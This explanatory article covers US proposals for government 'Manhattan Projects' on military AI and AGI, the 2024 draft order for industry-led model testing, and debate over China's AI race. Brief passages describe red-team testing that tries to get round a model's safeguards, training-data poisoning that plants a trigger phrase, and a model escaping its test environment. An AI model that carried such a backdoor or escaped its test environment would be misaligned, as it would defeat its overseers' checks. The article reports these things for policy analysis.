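# Government "Manhattan Projects" for military AI, and industry-led bodies for testing and securing AI models

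## The Manhattan Project, military AI and the testing of AI models

In the United States, "Manhattan Project" has become a common name for proposals that the federal government organise the development of artificial intelligence, or of weapons that use it, much as it once organised the building of the atomic bomb. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build the most capable general-purpose AI systems, known as frontier models. In a separate debate, officials, researchers and the companies themselves disagree about who should check these models for dangers.

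In July 2024, allies of Donald Trump, who was then campaigning to return to the presidency, were drafting an executive order (a written instruction from the president to federal agencies) that would launch a series of "Manhattan Projects" for military technology. According to The Washington Post's *Trump allies draft AI order to launch ‘Manhattan Projects’ for defense* (2024), the same draft would create "industry-led" agencies to test AI models and protect systems from foreign adversaries.

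### The wartime programme

The Manhattan Project ran from 1942 to 1946 and built the first atomic bombs. Scientists led the early work. In October 1939 President Franklin Roosevelt set up a committee to study uranium, after Albert Einstein had warned him that "extremely powerful bombs" were conceivable and that Germany was probably working on them. University laboratories continued the research until 1942, when it became clear that making bomb fuel would take huge factories. The Army took over because its Corps of Engineers knew how to build them and it could keep the work secret. From then on, according to *The Manhattan Project*, the Energy Department's official history (Gosling, 2010), "scientists played a supporting role in the construction enterprise".

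Leslie Groves, an Army engineer who had overseen the building of the Pentagon, took command of the project in September 1942. The Army bought land, awarded contracts, built towns, guarded the sites and set the timetable. Private companies built and ran most of the plants. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Stone & Webster built the electromagnetic plant for separating uranium, Tennessee Eastman operated it, and Westinghouse, General Electric and Allis-Chalmers supplied equipment. Scientists at Chicago, Berkeley and Columbia worked out the processes, while a laboratory at Los Alamos in New Mexico, under the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, designed the bomb. The arrangement caused friction with the Chicago scientists, who were disappointed to learn that a private firm would build and run the plutonium plant that grew out of their research. The programme was still fully state-directed, because the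 government set the goal, provided the money and made the main decisions, even though contractors employed most of the workforce.

The Manhattan Project also had one goal and one customer. The Congressional Research Service's 2009 report *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* treats both as central to the project's success. Because only the bomb mattered, Groves could pay for several methods of making fuel at once when nobody could tell which would work. He could also skip the pilot plants that manufacturers normally build first, but this led to breakdowns. When the first electromagnetic units started up in late 1943, vacuum tanks leaked, welds failed and magnet coils shorted out, and Groves shut down the first production line. The first four lines did not run together until April 1944, four months late.

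In *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, Wellerstein (2013) traced the often-repeated figure of about 125,000 workers to a once-secret personnel report and found that it describes only the peak, in June 1944. Turnover was high, averaging 20% a month among construction workers at Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington state, and total hires reached about 610,000 by the end of 1946. Wellerstein estimates that roughly half a million people, or about one American in 250, worked on the bomb before the war ended. The estimate is rough because it relies on an assumed average turnover rate and counts anyone hired twice as two people.

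The Manhattan Project cost about $2.2 billion, which the Congressional Research Service converts to $22 billion in 2008 dollars. An early estimate for 1942 to 1944 was $148 million. In its most expensive year, the project took 1% of federal spending and 0.4% of national output. The Congressional Research Service dates that year to 1946, but this looks like a mistake. Monthly figures from the standard official history, which a reader posted under Wellerstein's article, show $939 million in 1944 and $281 million in 1946, and only the 1944 sum is large enough to give those percentages. *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025) puts the same share of today's economy at $100 billion a year, though the original project reached that rate only at its peak.

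Groves kept the project secret by dividing up knowledge. Workers learned only what their own task required, and nobody could travel between sites without his permission, according to the Nuclear Museum. Oppenheimer won an exception at Los Alamos, where he insisted that scientists needed weekly meetings to solve hard problems. Many workers found out what they had been making when they heard about Hiroshima on the radio. Even so, Soviet spies infiltrated the project, and it led to more than 1,500 leak investigations, according to a declassified volume of the Army's history cited by Aftergood (2014).

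Secrecy also determined who could check the programme. The Secretary of War discouraged members of Congress from asking questions, and in February 1944 congressional leaders gave the War Department almost unlimited funding without knowing what it was for. Gosling regards this as a practical advantage, because Groves could make decisions with little regard for ordinary politics. Reviews did take place, but inside the project. In November 1942 Groves had the whole plan examined by a professor from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and three representatives of DuPont, the chemical company he wanted to take on the plutonium work. The same month, the project's leaders discovered that Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago research, was building the first experimental reactor under a university sports stand in the middle of the city, and that he had told neither Groves nor the supervising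 committee. Groves and a group of the project's own scientists spent several days assessing the danger and concluded that it was small. When the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere, his colleagues did the calculation and judged it extremely unlikely. Both judgements were right, but they were made by people working on the project.

### Three uses of the name

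The 2024 draft order used "Manhattan Projects" in the plural to mean a set of programmes to develop military technology. The government would be the buyer, as it was in 1942, but it would be buying many products.

Four months later the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" with a different aim, to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI). MeriTalk reported that the commission defined AGI as systems as good as or better than humans in every cognitive domain, which is close to the usual definition. Like the original Manhattan Project, this proposal has a single stated goal, but there is no agreed test for having reached it, and AGI's eventual users would include almost everybody.

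The third use is in science. In November 2025 the Trump administration launched the Genesis Mission to apply AI to research using large federal scientific datasets. The White House described it as "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project" (quoted in Hendrix, 2025, *Trump Executive Order Launches AI ‘Genesis Mission’*). The mission has many goals because it supports research in many fields. In that respect it is closer to the energy research programmes that the Congressional Research Service contrasted with the bomb project than to the bomb project itself.

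Writers do not keep these uses apart. *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS and co-written by a serving Army general, mostly uses the term for data centres and power plants that soldiers would help to build and guard. So people who support or oppose "a Manhattan Project for AI" may have different projects in mind. Writers also disagree about whether the comparison with the bomb fits AI at all. Chessen and Martell, for example, would rather copy the Apollo moon programme.

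### Military AI

Military AI covers any use of AI by armed forces, from forecasting which spare parts will run out to steering weapons. One long-standing use is sorting images. Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017, uses image-recognition software to mark objects such as vehicles in drone and satellite pictures for human analysts to look at. Another use is guiding weapons. In the war in Ukraine, some attack drones can hold their course towards a target the pilot has picked even after jamming cuts the radio link.

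A newer kind of work is getting AI to run on equipment in the field, where connections are poor. On 2 December 2026 the British government announced that Arondite would help the Ministry of Defence do this, under a £180 million scheme that makes the state an early customer for British AI firms. Under the terms given in the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026), the companies develop technology to meet a need set by government and keep the intellectual property, an arrangement far from that of 1942. Governments buy much of what people call military AI this way, from private firms that also have other customers. The hardest disputes concern the narrower class of systems that choose or attack targets with little or no human decision-making.

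### Putting government orders first

Groves needed priority ratings as well as money to get materials. The wartime government rated each order, and factories filled the higher-rated orders first. The bomb project began with a middling rating, which Groves got raised within two days of taking over. He later recalled that almost everything in Washington had top priority for a week or two, until something else replaced it.

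The modern version of that system rests on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Under its rules, the government or its contractors can rate a purchase order either DO or the higher DX, which the Pentagon reserves for a short list of programmes. Suppliers generally have to accept rated orders. They must schedule DX orders ahead of DO orders, and DO orders ahead of unrated ones. They must also put the same rating on their own orders for the parts and materials they need, so the priority extends to their suppliers.

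Suppose a factory can make ten large electrical transformers by June. In January it accepts a DO order for all ten from a radar programme. In March it receives a DX order, also for ten by June, for a data centre that will train AI models for the military. Although the radar programme ordered earlier, the ratings require the factory to accept the data centre's order and fill it first, so the radar programme has to wait. A private electricity company with an unrated order would wait longer still. The law protects the factory from having to pay damages for delays caused by following the ratings.

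A DX rating decides who gets scarce goods first but does not increase the supply, so a factory that can make only ten transformers by June still makes ten. Ratings therefore work best when few programmes have one. This is a problem for the commission's AGI proposal, which sought a DX rating for "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem", according to the text quoted in Hyperdimensional's *Questions Unasked and Unanswered*. That phrase could cover chips, cooling equipment, generators and much else. Giving priority to nearly a whole industry would push back other defence work and civilian buyers.

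Besides issuing priority ratings, the act allows the government to make loans and purchase commitments that expand production, and to demand information from companies. President Joe Biden used this last power in his 2023 executive order on AI, which required developers of the largest models to report their safety test results. Officials have since threatened to use the act against AI companies more directly.

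### What an evaluation is, and who can run one

Those test results come from evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. For example, to test whether a model could break into a company's computers, a tester sets up a small imitation network on isolated machines, leaves a known flaw in one server and hides a file behind it. The model can type commands and is given two hours to fetch the file. The tester runs this a hundred times, and if the model gets the file thirty times, its score is 30%.

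A high test score shows that a model can do the task, but a low one may mean that it can't, that the tester gave it poor tools, or that it refused because its developer had trained it to turn down such requests. Testers who care about the worst case therefore ask for a version with the refusals removed. They test the safeguards separately, by putting the refusals back and trying to get round them. Some tests also need human participants. To find out whether a model helps beginners do something dangerous, a tester can give one group the model and another only the internet, and compare how far each gets. Researchers call the difference uplift.

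Who runs a test matters because evaluators differ in their access to the model and their interest in the result. The developer has the best access, since it can remove the model's refusals, see every step the model took and repeat the test as often as it likes. It also wants to sell the model. An industry body set up by several developers can write common tests and compare results across companies, but if the developers fund and govern it, its work is still self-evaluation. A third-party evaluator, such as the American non-profit METR, has no model to sell, although it usually depends on the developer for access and so may see an early version, for a few weeks, on terms the developer drafted.

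Government bodies can also test AI models, as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, does in the United States and the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) does in Britain. Government testers can draw on secret knowledge that no company should have, such as how nuclear weapons work, and a legislature could give them the right to demand access to models. But if the government ran its own programme to develop AGI, its testers would no longer be independent, and their evaluation would also be a kind of self-evaluation, much like the reviews of 1942.

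### What there is to secure

The draft order's other task for industry was to "secure systems from foreign adversaries". For AI developers this mainly means protecting model weights, research and infrastructure from theft and sabotage. Weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine how it responds. Training may cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more, but a thief who copies the files containing the weights, and has enough chips to run the model, gets it without paying for the training. The Manhattan Project was less exposed to this kind of theft, because a spy who stole a bomb design would still have needed factories to make the fuel. Chessen and Martell expect training costs to reach perhaps $100 billion by 2027, and argue that models will then be national assets and should be guarded accordingly.

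Research is harder to secure because it includes employees' knowledge of which training methods worked, which failed, and how to get more out of the same chips. Infrastructure means data centres and their power, cooling and networks. Sabotage is as much of a worry here as theft. An attacker could stop a training run by damaging a power supply. An attacker with access to the training data could, less visibly, plant examples that make the finished model misbehave when its input contains a particular phrase.

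AI companies own nearly all of what needs protecting, while the government has most of the intelligence about who is trying to steal it, so neither can protect it well alone. In the Manhattan Project, the Army handled security through a section that watched over people, plants and information at every site. The CSIS article proposes a looser modern version, in which Army teams of counterintelligence agents, signals analysts and cyber specialists would work with the FBI and the civilian cyber agency to help companies understand how they are likely to be attacked. The 2024 draft, as reported, would have given the lead to industry. Its wording covers only foreign adversaries, so a careless employee, or a model that gets out of its test environment, would seem to fall outside it.

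## The 2024 draft order for military "Manhattan Projects" and industry-led evaluators

Almost everything publicly known about the draft order comes from one Washington Post story, published in mid-July 2024 during the week of the Republican convention. The paper's reporters had seen a copy that no other outlet had. They quoted a few phrases and summarised the rest in a couple of sentences, so debate about the draft is based on very little of its text.

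### What the draft contained

The draft had a section titled "Make America First in AI", though the newspaper did not say which proposals came under it. The order would have launched the Manhattan Projects, created the "industry-led" agencies, and started an immediate review of "unnecessary and burdensome regulations".

The industry-led agencies would have been a sharp break from President Biden's 2023 order, under which companies did the testing but had to show officials the results. Under the draft, the agencies would have evaluated the models, and it is unclear whether officials would have seen the results.

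The draft also went well beyond the Republican Party's 2024 platform, which did not include the Manhattan Projects or the industry-led agencies. The platform pledged to repeal Biden's order and to support AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". Desmarais (2024), in *As Donald Trump's second administration begins to takes shape*, described the repeal as the platform's only commitment on AI.

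### Who wrote it, and who disowned it

The draft has no named author. One anonymous person told The Washington Post that employees of the America First Policy Institute had been involved. The institute is a nonprofit then led by Larry Kudlow, formerly Trump's chief economic adviser, and other officials from Trump's first term. "Involved" could mean anything from writing the whole document to commenting on it.

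Hilton Beckham, the institute's spokeswoman, said that the draft did not represent its "official position" and that the institute did not coordinate with any campaign. She added that it receives thousands of policy ideas and that this was one of them. Her description suggests that the draft came from outside the institute, which is hard to reconcile with the anonymous account, although both could be true if staff had worked on somebody else's text. The Trump campaign neither endorsed nor rejected the draft. It replied with a link to a 2023 blog post, which warned readers not to treat any policy announcement as official unless it came from Trump or an authorised member of his team.

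Some later coverage dropped these caveats. After the election, Packet Storm, a computer security site, carried an article that attributed the "Make America First in AI" slogan to Trump allies at the institute, as if the institute had announced the plan. The article did add that the order existed only as a "speculative draft". Desmarais was more careful in December 2024, mentioning only reports that Trump's allies were looking into Manhattan Projects and noting that Trump himself had said little about AI during the campaign.

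The Heritage Foundation, another conservative think tank, was also preparing AI policies as part of Project 2025, its blueprint for a second Trump term, and the campaign had distanced itself from that as well. Trump's best-known supporters also disagreed about regulation. Elon Musk had backed a California bill that would have required AI developers to take care to prevent catastrophic harm, but the state's governor vetoed it in September 2024. The draft is therefore better evidence of what one group of allies wanted than of what Trump had decided.

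### What is still unknown

It is unclear whether the full text was ever published. The reported parts do not specify which weapons or other technologies the drafters had in mind, how many programmes they wanted, or whether the military or private companies would have run them.

They do not include a budget either. An executive order cannot pay for a weapons programme without money from Congress, and the two orders through which Trump changed AI policy in January 2025 both carry a standard clause that limits them to the funds Congress provides. The plan may have been for something far smaller than the original Manhattan Project, with the name used only to convey urgency.

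The biggest unknown is what the "industry-led" agencies would have been. Agencies are normally part of the government, but the reported wording could describe either a federal office that takes advice from companies or a private association with official approval. It is also unknown who would have appointed the leaders and paid the staff, whether developers could have refused to take part, and whether a bad result could have stopped a release. These details would determine whether the agencies were regulators with the power to block releases or something closer to consultants, testing only willing companies and keeping the results private.

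### The case for joining weapons money to light oversight

The drafters' own arguments have not been reported, but Trump's allies often made the general case, then and later, starting from competition with China. In a 2024 interview on the *All-In* podcast, hosted by a group of technology investors, Trump said that Silicon Valley "geniuses" had told him the country needed more energy for AI to compete with China. On this view, losing the lead in AI would threaten national security, so the government should spend money to keep it.

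The argument next held that because private companies build the leading models, the government helps most by buying from them and otherwise staying out of the way. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) similarly called for freeing the private sector from "bureaucratic red tape". The idea went back to Trump's first term, when, according to the R Street Institute's *AI Policy in the Trump Administration and Congress after the 2024 Elections*, his chief technology officer argued for a "light-touch approach" and a 2020 memorandum gave federal agencies guidance on regulating AI.

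Supporters also thought rules hurt small companies most. JD Vance, then a senator and later vice president, told a Senate committee in July 2024 that regulation could make it harder for new companies to innovate. The investor Marc Andreessen said the enemy was "regulatory capture", in which established companies bend rules to suit themselves and keep rivals out. After the election he said Trump's victory "felt like a boot off the throat", as quoted by Friedland in a newsletter from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

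Critics particularly objected to Biden's use of the Defense Production Act. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, told Reason (2025) that it was typical of an administration that stressed AI's possible risks over its benefits. Someone who agrees with him can consistently support the draft, because they can favour spending defence money on weapons while opposing the use of defence powers to make software companies file safety reports.

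The government can oversee commercial models lightly and still test its weapons. When the Pentagon buys a drone, it can write tests into the contract and refuse to pay if the drone fails. General-purpose models are harder to handle this way because developers sell them to the armed forces and to everybody else. The Pentagon's contract protects the Pentagon, and military tests would not necessarily look for the dangers a model poses in the hands of the public.

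The argument about regulatory capture also counts against the draft. If large developers ran the agency that evaluated models, they could design tests that suited their own products or that start-ups could not afford. Andreessen's worry about government rules would then apply to private ones. This risk would depend on who governed the agency, which nobody has reported.

Free-market writers instead complained that the policy was less hands-off than it claimed. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Trump’s AI Action Plan* criticized parts of the 2025 plan for echoing the central planning that conservatives reject elsewhere. The same criticism would apply more strongly to the draft, because a set of Manhattan Projects is far from leaving AI development to the market. Susan Ariel Aaronson, a professor of international affairs, doubted the deregulatory part. Trump's own 2020 order on trustworthy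 AI called for models to be accountable and transparent, among other things, and she told Desmarais that many of these aims could not be achieved without some form of regulation.

### The conflict of interest

The Washington Post named Anduril, Palantir and Scale as likely to gain from greater military spending on AI. Anduril makes drones and other autonomous weapons, Palantir sells data analysis software, and Scale prepares the data that developers use to train models. All three already had Pentagon contracts, and key executives at the companies had supported Trump and had close ties to his party. The newspaper did not report that the draft named these companies or that they had helped write it.

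The ties between suppliers and policymakers grew closer once Trump took office. *White House Orders Muscular AI Policy*, published the following week, reports that he assigned three officials to write a new AI plan. They included Michael Kratsios, a former managing director of Scale, and David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had hosted a fundraiser for Trump shortly before the draft came to light. Past employment does not prove favouritism, and a president who wants advisers who understand AI will find many of them in the industry. Still, some of the people deciding how much the government should spend on military AI, and how lightly it should regulate AI companies, came from businesses with a stake in those decisions.

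When that plan appeared in July 2025, more than 90 organisations, including labour unions and consumer groups, published a rival plan and called the administration's approach "a massive handout to the tech industry". The directors of the AI Now Institute, which helped organise the protest, said that "Big Tech interests" had written the White House plan. These critics were responding to a published government policy, not the 2024 draft, so they had more evidence to work from.

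The testing agencies raised a more direct conflict of interest, because the companies being tested would have led the testing. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, made the most developed version of this objection in response to a later proposal, from 2026, for a working group of executives and officials to design government reviews of new models. She argued that a group designed together with the companies it reviews cannot be independent. She compared AI with medicines, where drug companies run their own clinical trials but must follow rules set by the Food and Drug Administration.

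Hatheway's evidence also helps to explain the appeal of industry-led testing. Nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power is in private hands, she wrote, and nearly 70% of people with new doctorates in AI go straight into companies. Most of the researchers able to evaluate frontier models work for the developers. A supporter of the draft could argue from these figures that industry should do the testing because it has the people and the computers. Hatheway takes them as evidence that enforcement is weak when the only capable auditors work for the companies being audited. The disagreement is over whether the government could hire enough good testers of its own.

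Some of Trump's supporters also distrusted company testing. In 2026 a coalition of conservative groups led by Humans First urged him to make safety tests compulsory before developers release frontier models. The signatories, who included his former chief strategist Steve Bannon, wrote that companies could not be trusted to police themselves and compared AI with nuclear material and aircraft, according to The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models*.

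### What came back in January 2025

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office. The White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) listed it in a single line, as one of 78 orders and other presidential actions being cancelled. Its opening section attacked diversity programmes, border policy and climate policy but did not mention AI. Biden's AI order had amended an older declaration of emergency over cyberattacks, so Trump also had to notify Congress in March. That emergency stayed in force, according to the letter printed in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025).

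Fortune (2025) reported that for three days it was unclear whether Trump would replace the old order. On 23 January he signed the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), which made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". He gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan and told them to immediately review everything agencies had done under Biden's order. Agencies were to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of the new policy, and to grant all the exemptions they legally could until those changes were made. The White House budget office had 60 days to revise two memoranda on how federal agencies use and buy AI.

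The January order's immediate review resembles the one in the 2024 draft. The wording is also similar. *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025), a White House fact sheet issued with the order, criticized "unnecessarily burdensome requirements". But "burdensome" is a common word in Republican writing about regulation, and the same fact sheet used the platform's phrase about free speech and human flourishing almost exactly. The platform is a more certain source for the January order than the draft. The review may also have been narrower than the drafters wanted, because it covered only actions that followed from Biden's order.

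The Council on Foreign Relations judged that repealing Biden's order changed little in itself, because agencies had essentially finished the tasks it set them, but that the review of their work could matter more. Fortune reported that the efforts at risk included those to limit the government's use of AI tools that discriminate by race, gender or disability. Biden's policy was easy to undo because he had made it by executive order. Deb Raji, a fellow at Mozilla whom Friedland cited, had noted that laws passed by Congress are much harder to reverse. The next president could have undone any agencies created by the 2024 draft in the same way.

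Neither January order set up a military Manhattan Project or an industry-led evaluator. Ten months later, the administration compared its Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project, but that mission is about science. The administration also kept the US AI Safety Institute, the government testing body that Biden had created, and reorganised it as CAISI. The institute's survival had been uncertain. In November 2024 one academic told TIME that Trump's side almost certainly saw it as an obstacle to innovation, while another interviewee thought most Republicans supported it.

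In *AFPI Responds to New AI EO* (Mahmood, 2026), the America First Policy Institute's director of AI policy praised an order that Trump had just signed because it would let the "national security enterprise" test the most powerful models. Testing would still be voluntary for developers, but the testers he had in mind worked for the government.

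## Proposals for a state programme to build artificial general intelligence

Congress created the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) in 2000 to report on how trade with China affects national security. In November 2024, the commission published an annual report with 32 recommendations. Cleveland (2024), in *Opening Statement of Robin Cleveland, Chairman*, said the commissioners had approved the report unanimously and voted to designate ten recommendations as particularly important. The top one asked Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI).

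USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) gives two different standards for AGI in one sentence. AGI would be "as good as or better than" people in all cognitive domains, and it would also "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". A model that could do the work of an average lawyer, programmer and accountant would meet the first standard but not the second, which is closer to superintelligence. The journalist Garrison Lovely pointed this out in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*. Under such a definition, Congress could not tell when the programme had finished.

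The commissioners wanted Congress to give the executive branch "broad multiyear contracting authority", and funding to go with it, for AI, cloud and data centre companies. Congress usually votes money a year at a time, so an agency that promises a company five years of payments may never get the money. Multiyear authority would make such promises firmer, and a company could borrow against the contract to build a data centre that took two years to put up and several more to earn back its cost. The commissioners also asked for the DX rating, but they did not propose a budget.

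Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea to his colleagues, told Axios in early 2025 that the programme "has to be contract vehicles with AI companies" and that the commission had "sort of left that to the executive branch". He pointed out that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme had also relied on contracts with industry. However, the Army also ran the Manhattan Project and owned the result. The recommendation does not cover who would own an AGI, who would decide how to use it, or who would test it.

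Kuiken wanted a state programme because he thought the first country to build AGI would keep its lead. If China built it first, he said at a hearing reported by The Washington Times (2024), the United States would be at a "perpetual strategic disadvantage". When Axios asked about the danger of losing control of such a system, he acknowledged the risks and said the country would have to confront them along the way.

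### The evidence that China is racing

Another commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". Lovely searched the 793-page report for support and found the term AGI only where the commissioners recommended that the United States build it.

The commissioners did show that the Chinese state spends heavily on the chips and computing capacity that AI needs. One estimate they cited put state-led investment in the chip industry at more than $150 billion since 2014, and the government launched another fund of about $47 billion in May 2024. Officials were also moving data centres to western provinces with cheap land and power, and had set a target of raising national computing capacity by half between 2023 and 2025. A 2017 plan aimed to make China the world leader in AI by 2030. China has also run a crash programme before, building its own atomic bomb by 1964 through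 a national effort called Project 596.

But other evidence in the same chapter fits poorly with a race to AGI. About 50 Chinese companies were developing AI models in mid-2024, and the head of Baidu, one of the largest, complained that so many models wasted computing power. A government set on reaching AGI first would have good reason to pool its scarce chips. Instead, regulators were making each developer prepare between 20,000 and 70,000 questions to check that its chatbot gave politically safe answers. Military contracts also pointed to narrower uses of AI. Researchers examined almost 2,000 Chinese military contracts from 2020 and found that 119 concerned AI, more than half of them for autonomous vehicles or for surveillance and reconnaissance. That sample predates ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence of later priorities.

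Most analysts who looked at the question in 2025 rejected the premise that China was racing the United States to AGI. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) called the race narrative "misleading" and argued that Beijing cared most about spreading AI through the economy. It reported "no signs of a major investment" in a Manhattan-style project for AGI. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* collected similar views from Americans with little reason to play down the rivalry, including Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general. Schmidt and his co-author Selina Xu thought that American companies were letting AGI distract them while China worked on near-term applications.

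In March 2026 Kyle Chan made the same argument in Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. He wrote that Chinese companies were competing on efficiency, adoption and putting AI into cars, phones and robots. He named the founder of DeepSeek and the head of Alibaba as exceptions who talked about AGI. Chan attributed the difference partly to policy and partly to American export controls, which leave Chinese companies short of advanced chips.

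That same month, however, the Chinese government adopted a new Five-Year Plan that includes an instruction to "explore pathways" to AGI. The Chinese term can also mean general-purpose AI, which was a safe reading when Beijing used it in 2017. In *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, Qian argues that this reading no longer holds, because the new plan mentions general-purpose models separately. She also notes that a professor who works on AGI briefed the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, in April 2025. Still, the plan's executive summary doesn't mention AGI, and "explore" is a much weaker word than "race". Qian thinks a movement of scientists and companies is slowly gaining influence with the government. Many of them expect human-level AI to need robots that learn from the physical world, which would take longer than the software-only route that American labs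 favour.

Qian also warns against relying on what Chinese labs call their work. MiniMax, which other Chinese companies regard as purely commercial, claimed in February 2026 that AI was writing 80% of its new code. A state-backed institute in Shanghai claimed that its system had discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. Neither called this a step towards AGI, though American labs probably would have. Both claims come from the developers, but they mean that official documents not mentioning AGI is weak evidence about what Chinese systems can do.

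By November 2026 the commission was reporting that the gap in computing power remained significant, mainly because of American export controls, and that the Chinese military was trying to get Nvidia's best chips, according to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI*. In a joint report the same month, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) accused China of spreading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to make other countries depend on them. It also said that much of the models' apparent progress came from copying American models' capabilities.

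The Chinese state wants to lead in AI, and some Chinese labs want to build AGI, but there is no public evidence of a state programme to build it. A secret programme could exist, as the Manhattan Project did in the United States in 1942, but it would need a great many advanced chips, which China is short of.

Kuiken did not base his case for the programme on such evidence. After DeepSeek surprised Washington with a strong model in January 2025, he told Axios that Americans should assume "at any time we are going to be surprised" by how far China had got, and should not wait for intelligence agencies to warn them. Intelligence agencies do miss things, but someone who always assumes that China is further along than the evidence shows would support the programme whatever China was doing, so the assumption can't help Congress decide whether the programme is needed.

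### What became of the recommendation

Congress does not appear to have acted on the proposal. The commission can only advise, and its proposals "are often not acted upon", according to trade lawyers at Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg in *Repealing PNTR, Eliminating De Minimis Among China Commission Recommendations*. Axios reported in early 2025 that a large budget bill was occupying most of lawmakers' attention, but expected work on specific legislation to pick up.

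The commission's priorities also seem to have changed. The first item in USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) is a proposal to combine the offices that enforce export controls and sanctions. According to *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷：中国占尽优势，咱也得搞* (2026), from the Chinese news site 观察者网, Kuiken told Reuters in August 2026 that the commission's most important recommendation was a national strategy for data. When the House committee turned to Chinese models that November, its first set of recommendations was about building an American alternative, which would mean cheap open-weight models that businesses want to use.

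The phrase "Manhattan Project" caught on more than the policy did. Chris Wright, the energy secretary, used the comparison in July 2025, and people with more detailed plans cited the commission as a sign that Washington was starting to accept their ideas.

### Three more detailed plans

Leopold Aschenbrenner had described a government AGI project five months before the commission did, in a chapter called "The Project" in his book-length essay *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024. OpenAI had fired him as a researcher earlier that year, allegedly for leaking, after he wrote an internal memo criticising its security. He was mostly predicting that the government would start such a project, though he also thought it necessary. He expected AI to take over AI research, so that each advance would speed up the next, and thought superintelligence could arrive before 2030. He predicted that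 an attack, accident or alarming demonstration would get the security agencies' attention, and that the government would step in by about 2027 or 2028.

Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who run the company Gladstone AI, then spent a year working out how such a project could succeed or fail. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 100 people, including lab researchers, former special forces soldiers, intelligence officers and data centre builders. Most interviewees are anonymous, and the brothers blacked out many passages, so outsiders can't check much of the evidence.

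The CSIS article on what the Army could contribute, by Jake Kwon and Benjamin Jensen, came out in late 2025.

| | Aschenbrenner | Harris and Harris | CSIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | A joint venture of government, AI labs and cloud companies | Open: nationalisation, contracts or incentives | Mostly commercial |
| Funding | Trillions of dollars, with Congress involved | Public money for trial builds of secure data centres; guaranteed purchases of safer parts | Private investment, government-backed contracts, private-equity-style deals |
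| Siting | Researchers at one secure location; computing clusters in the United States or allied democracies | A new American data centre with its own gas power | Army bases and old bomb-project sites such as Oak Ridge |
| Staffing | A few hundred researchers from the leading labs | Lab researchers and chip designers working with intelligence agencies and former special forces | Company workers, with short surges of reservists and National Guard units |
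| Security | Government vetting and secure facilities | Protection against the best foreign spies, designed in from the start | Army teams advising companies alongside the FBI |
| Chain of command | The government's, in place of company executives' | Modelled on nuclear weapons | No single commander; the Army supports other agencies |

The joint venture is the most centralised of the three. Aschenbrenner compared it to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, and expected rival labs to merge their efforts more or less voluntarily. That would be close to soft nationalisation, in which the government controls companies without owning them. Harris and Harris did not want to get "bogged down" in the choice between owning the labs, hiring them and subsidising them, because they thought the practical problems came first. Some of their contacts had firmer views, including a researcher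 who took Jeremie Harris aside during a lab tour and asked him to recommend nationalising frontier research.

Kwon and Jensen wrote about American leadership in AI generally and did not set AGI as the goal. They argued that modern AI needs a wide network of companies more than a secluded town of scientists, because the basic mathematics is already public and progress comes from data, chips and refinement. A second project "will not hinge on a single breakthrough or a solitary lab", they wrote. They also wanted the Army to train soldiers to weld, wire buildings and run heavy equipment, so that the soldiers could later take jobs in the industry.

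Harris and Harris proposed two elements the other plans lack. American agencies would disrupt rival countries' projects while the programme was under way, a tactic similar to the deterrence scheme called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. The plan also included an "offramp", a way to get the technology to ordinary Americans once the government judged it could do so safely.

### The argument for a programme, and its weak points

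Supporters begin with the military advantage that AGI could give a country. Aschenbrenner and the Harris brothers both argue that AI able to do AI research would run as millions of copies working around the clock, so a lead of a few months could grow into a gap no rival could close. The leader could then use its systems to break into or disable an enemy's weapons and computers. If that is right, AGI matters more than any ordinary weapon, and the government can't leave it to companies.

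Nobody has shown that the lead would last that long or that the leader could turn it into power quickly. The leader would still have to turn better software into working weapons, build factories to make them and train troops to use them. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer whose reply Lovely published, asked what the United States would actually do with a year's head start. He considered mass hacking of Chinese labs, air strikes, selling China a licence and enjoying the economic growth, and found no sign that anybody calling for a race had picked one. Harris and Harris concede that an AI built to disable enemy systems is useless if it behaves unpredictably, and they think superintelligence may be impossible to control.

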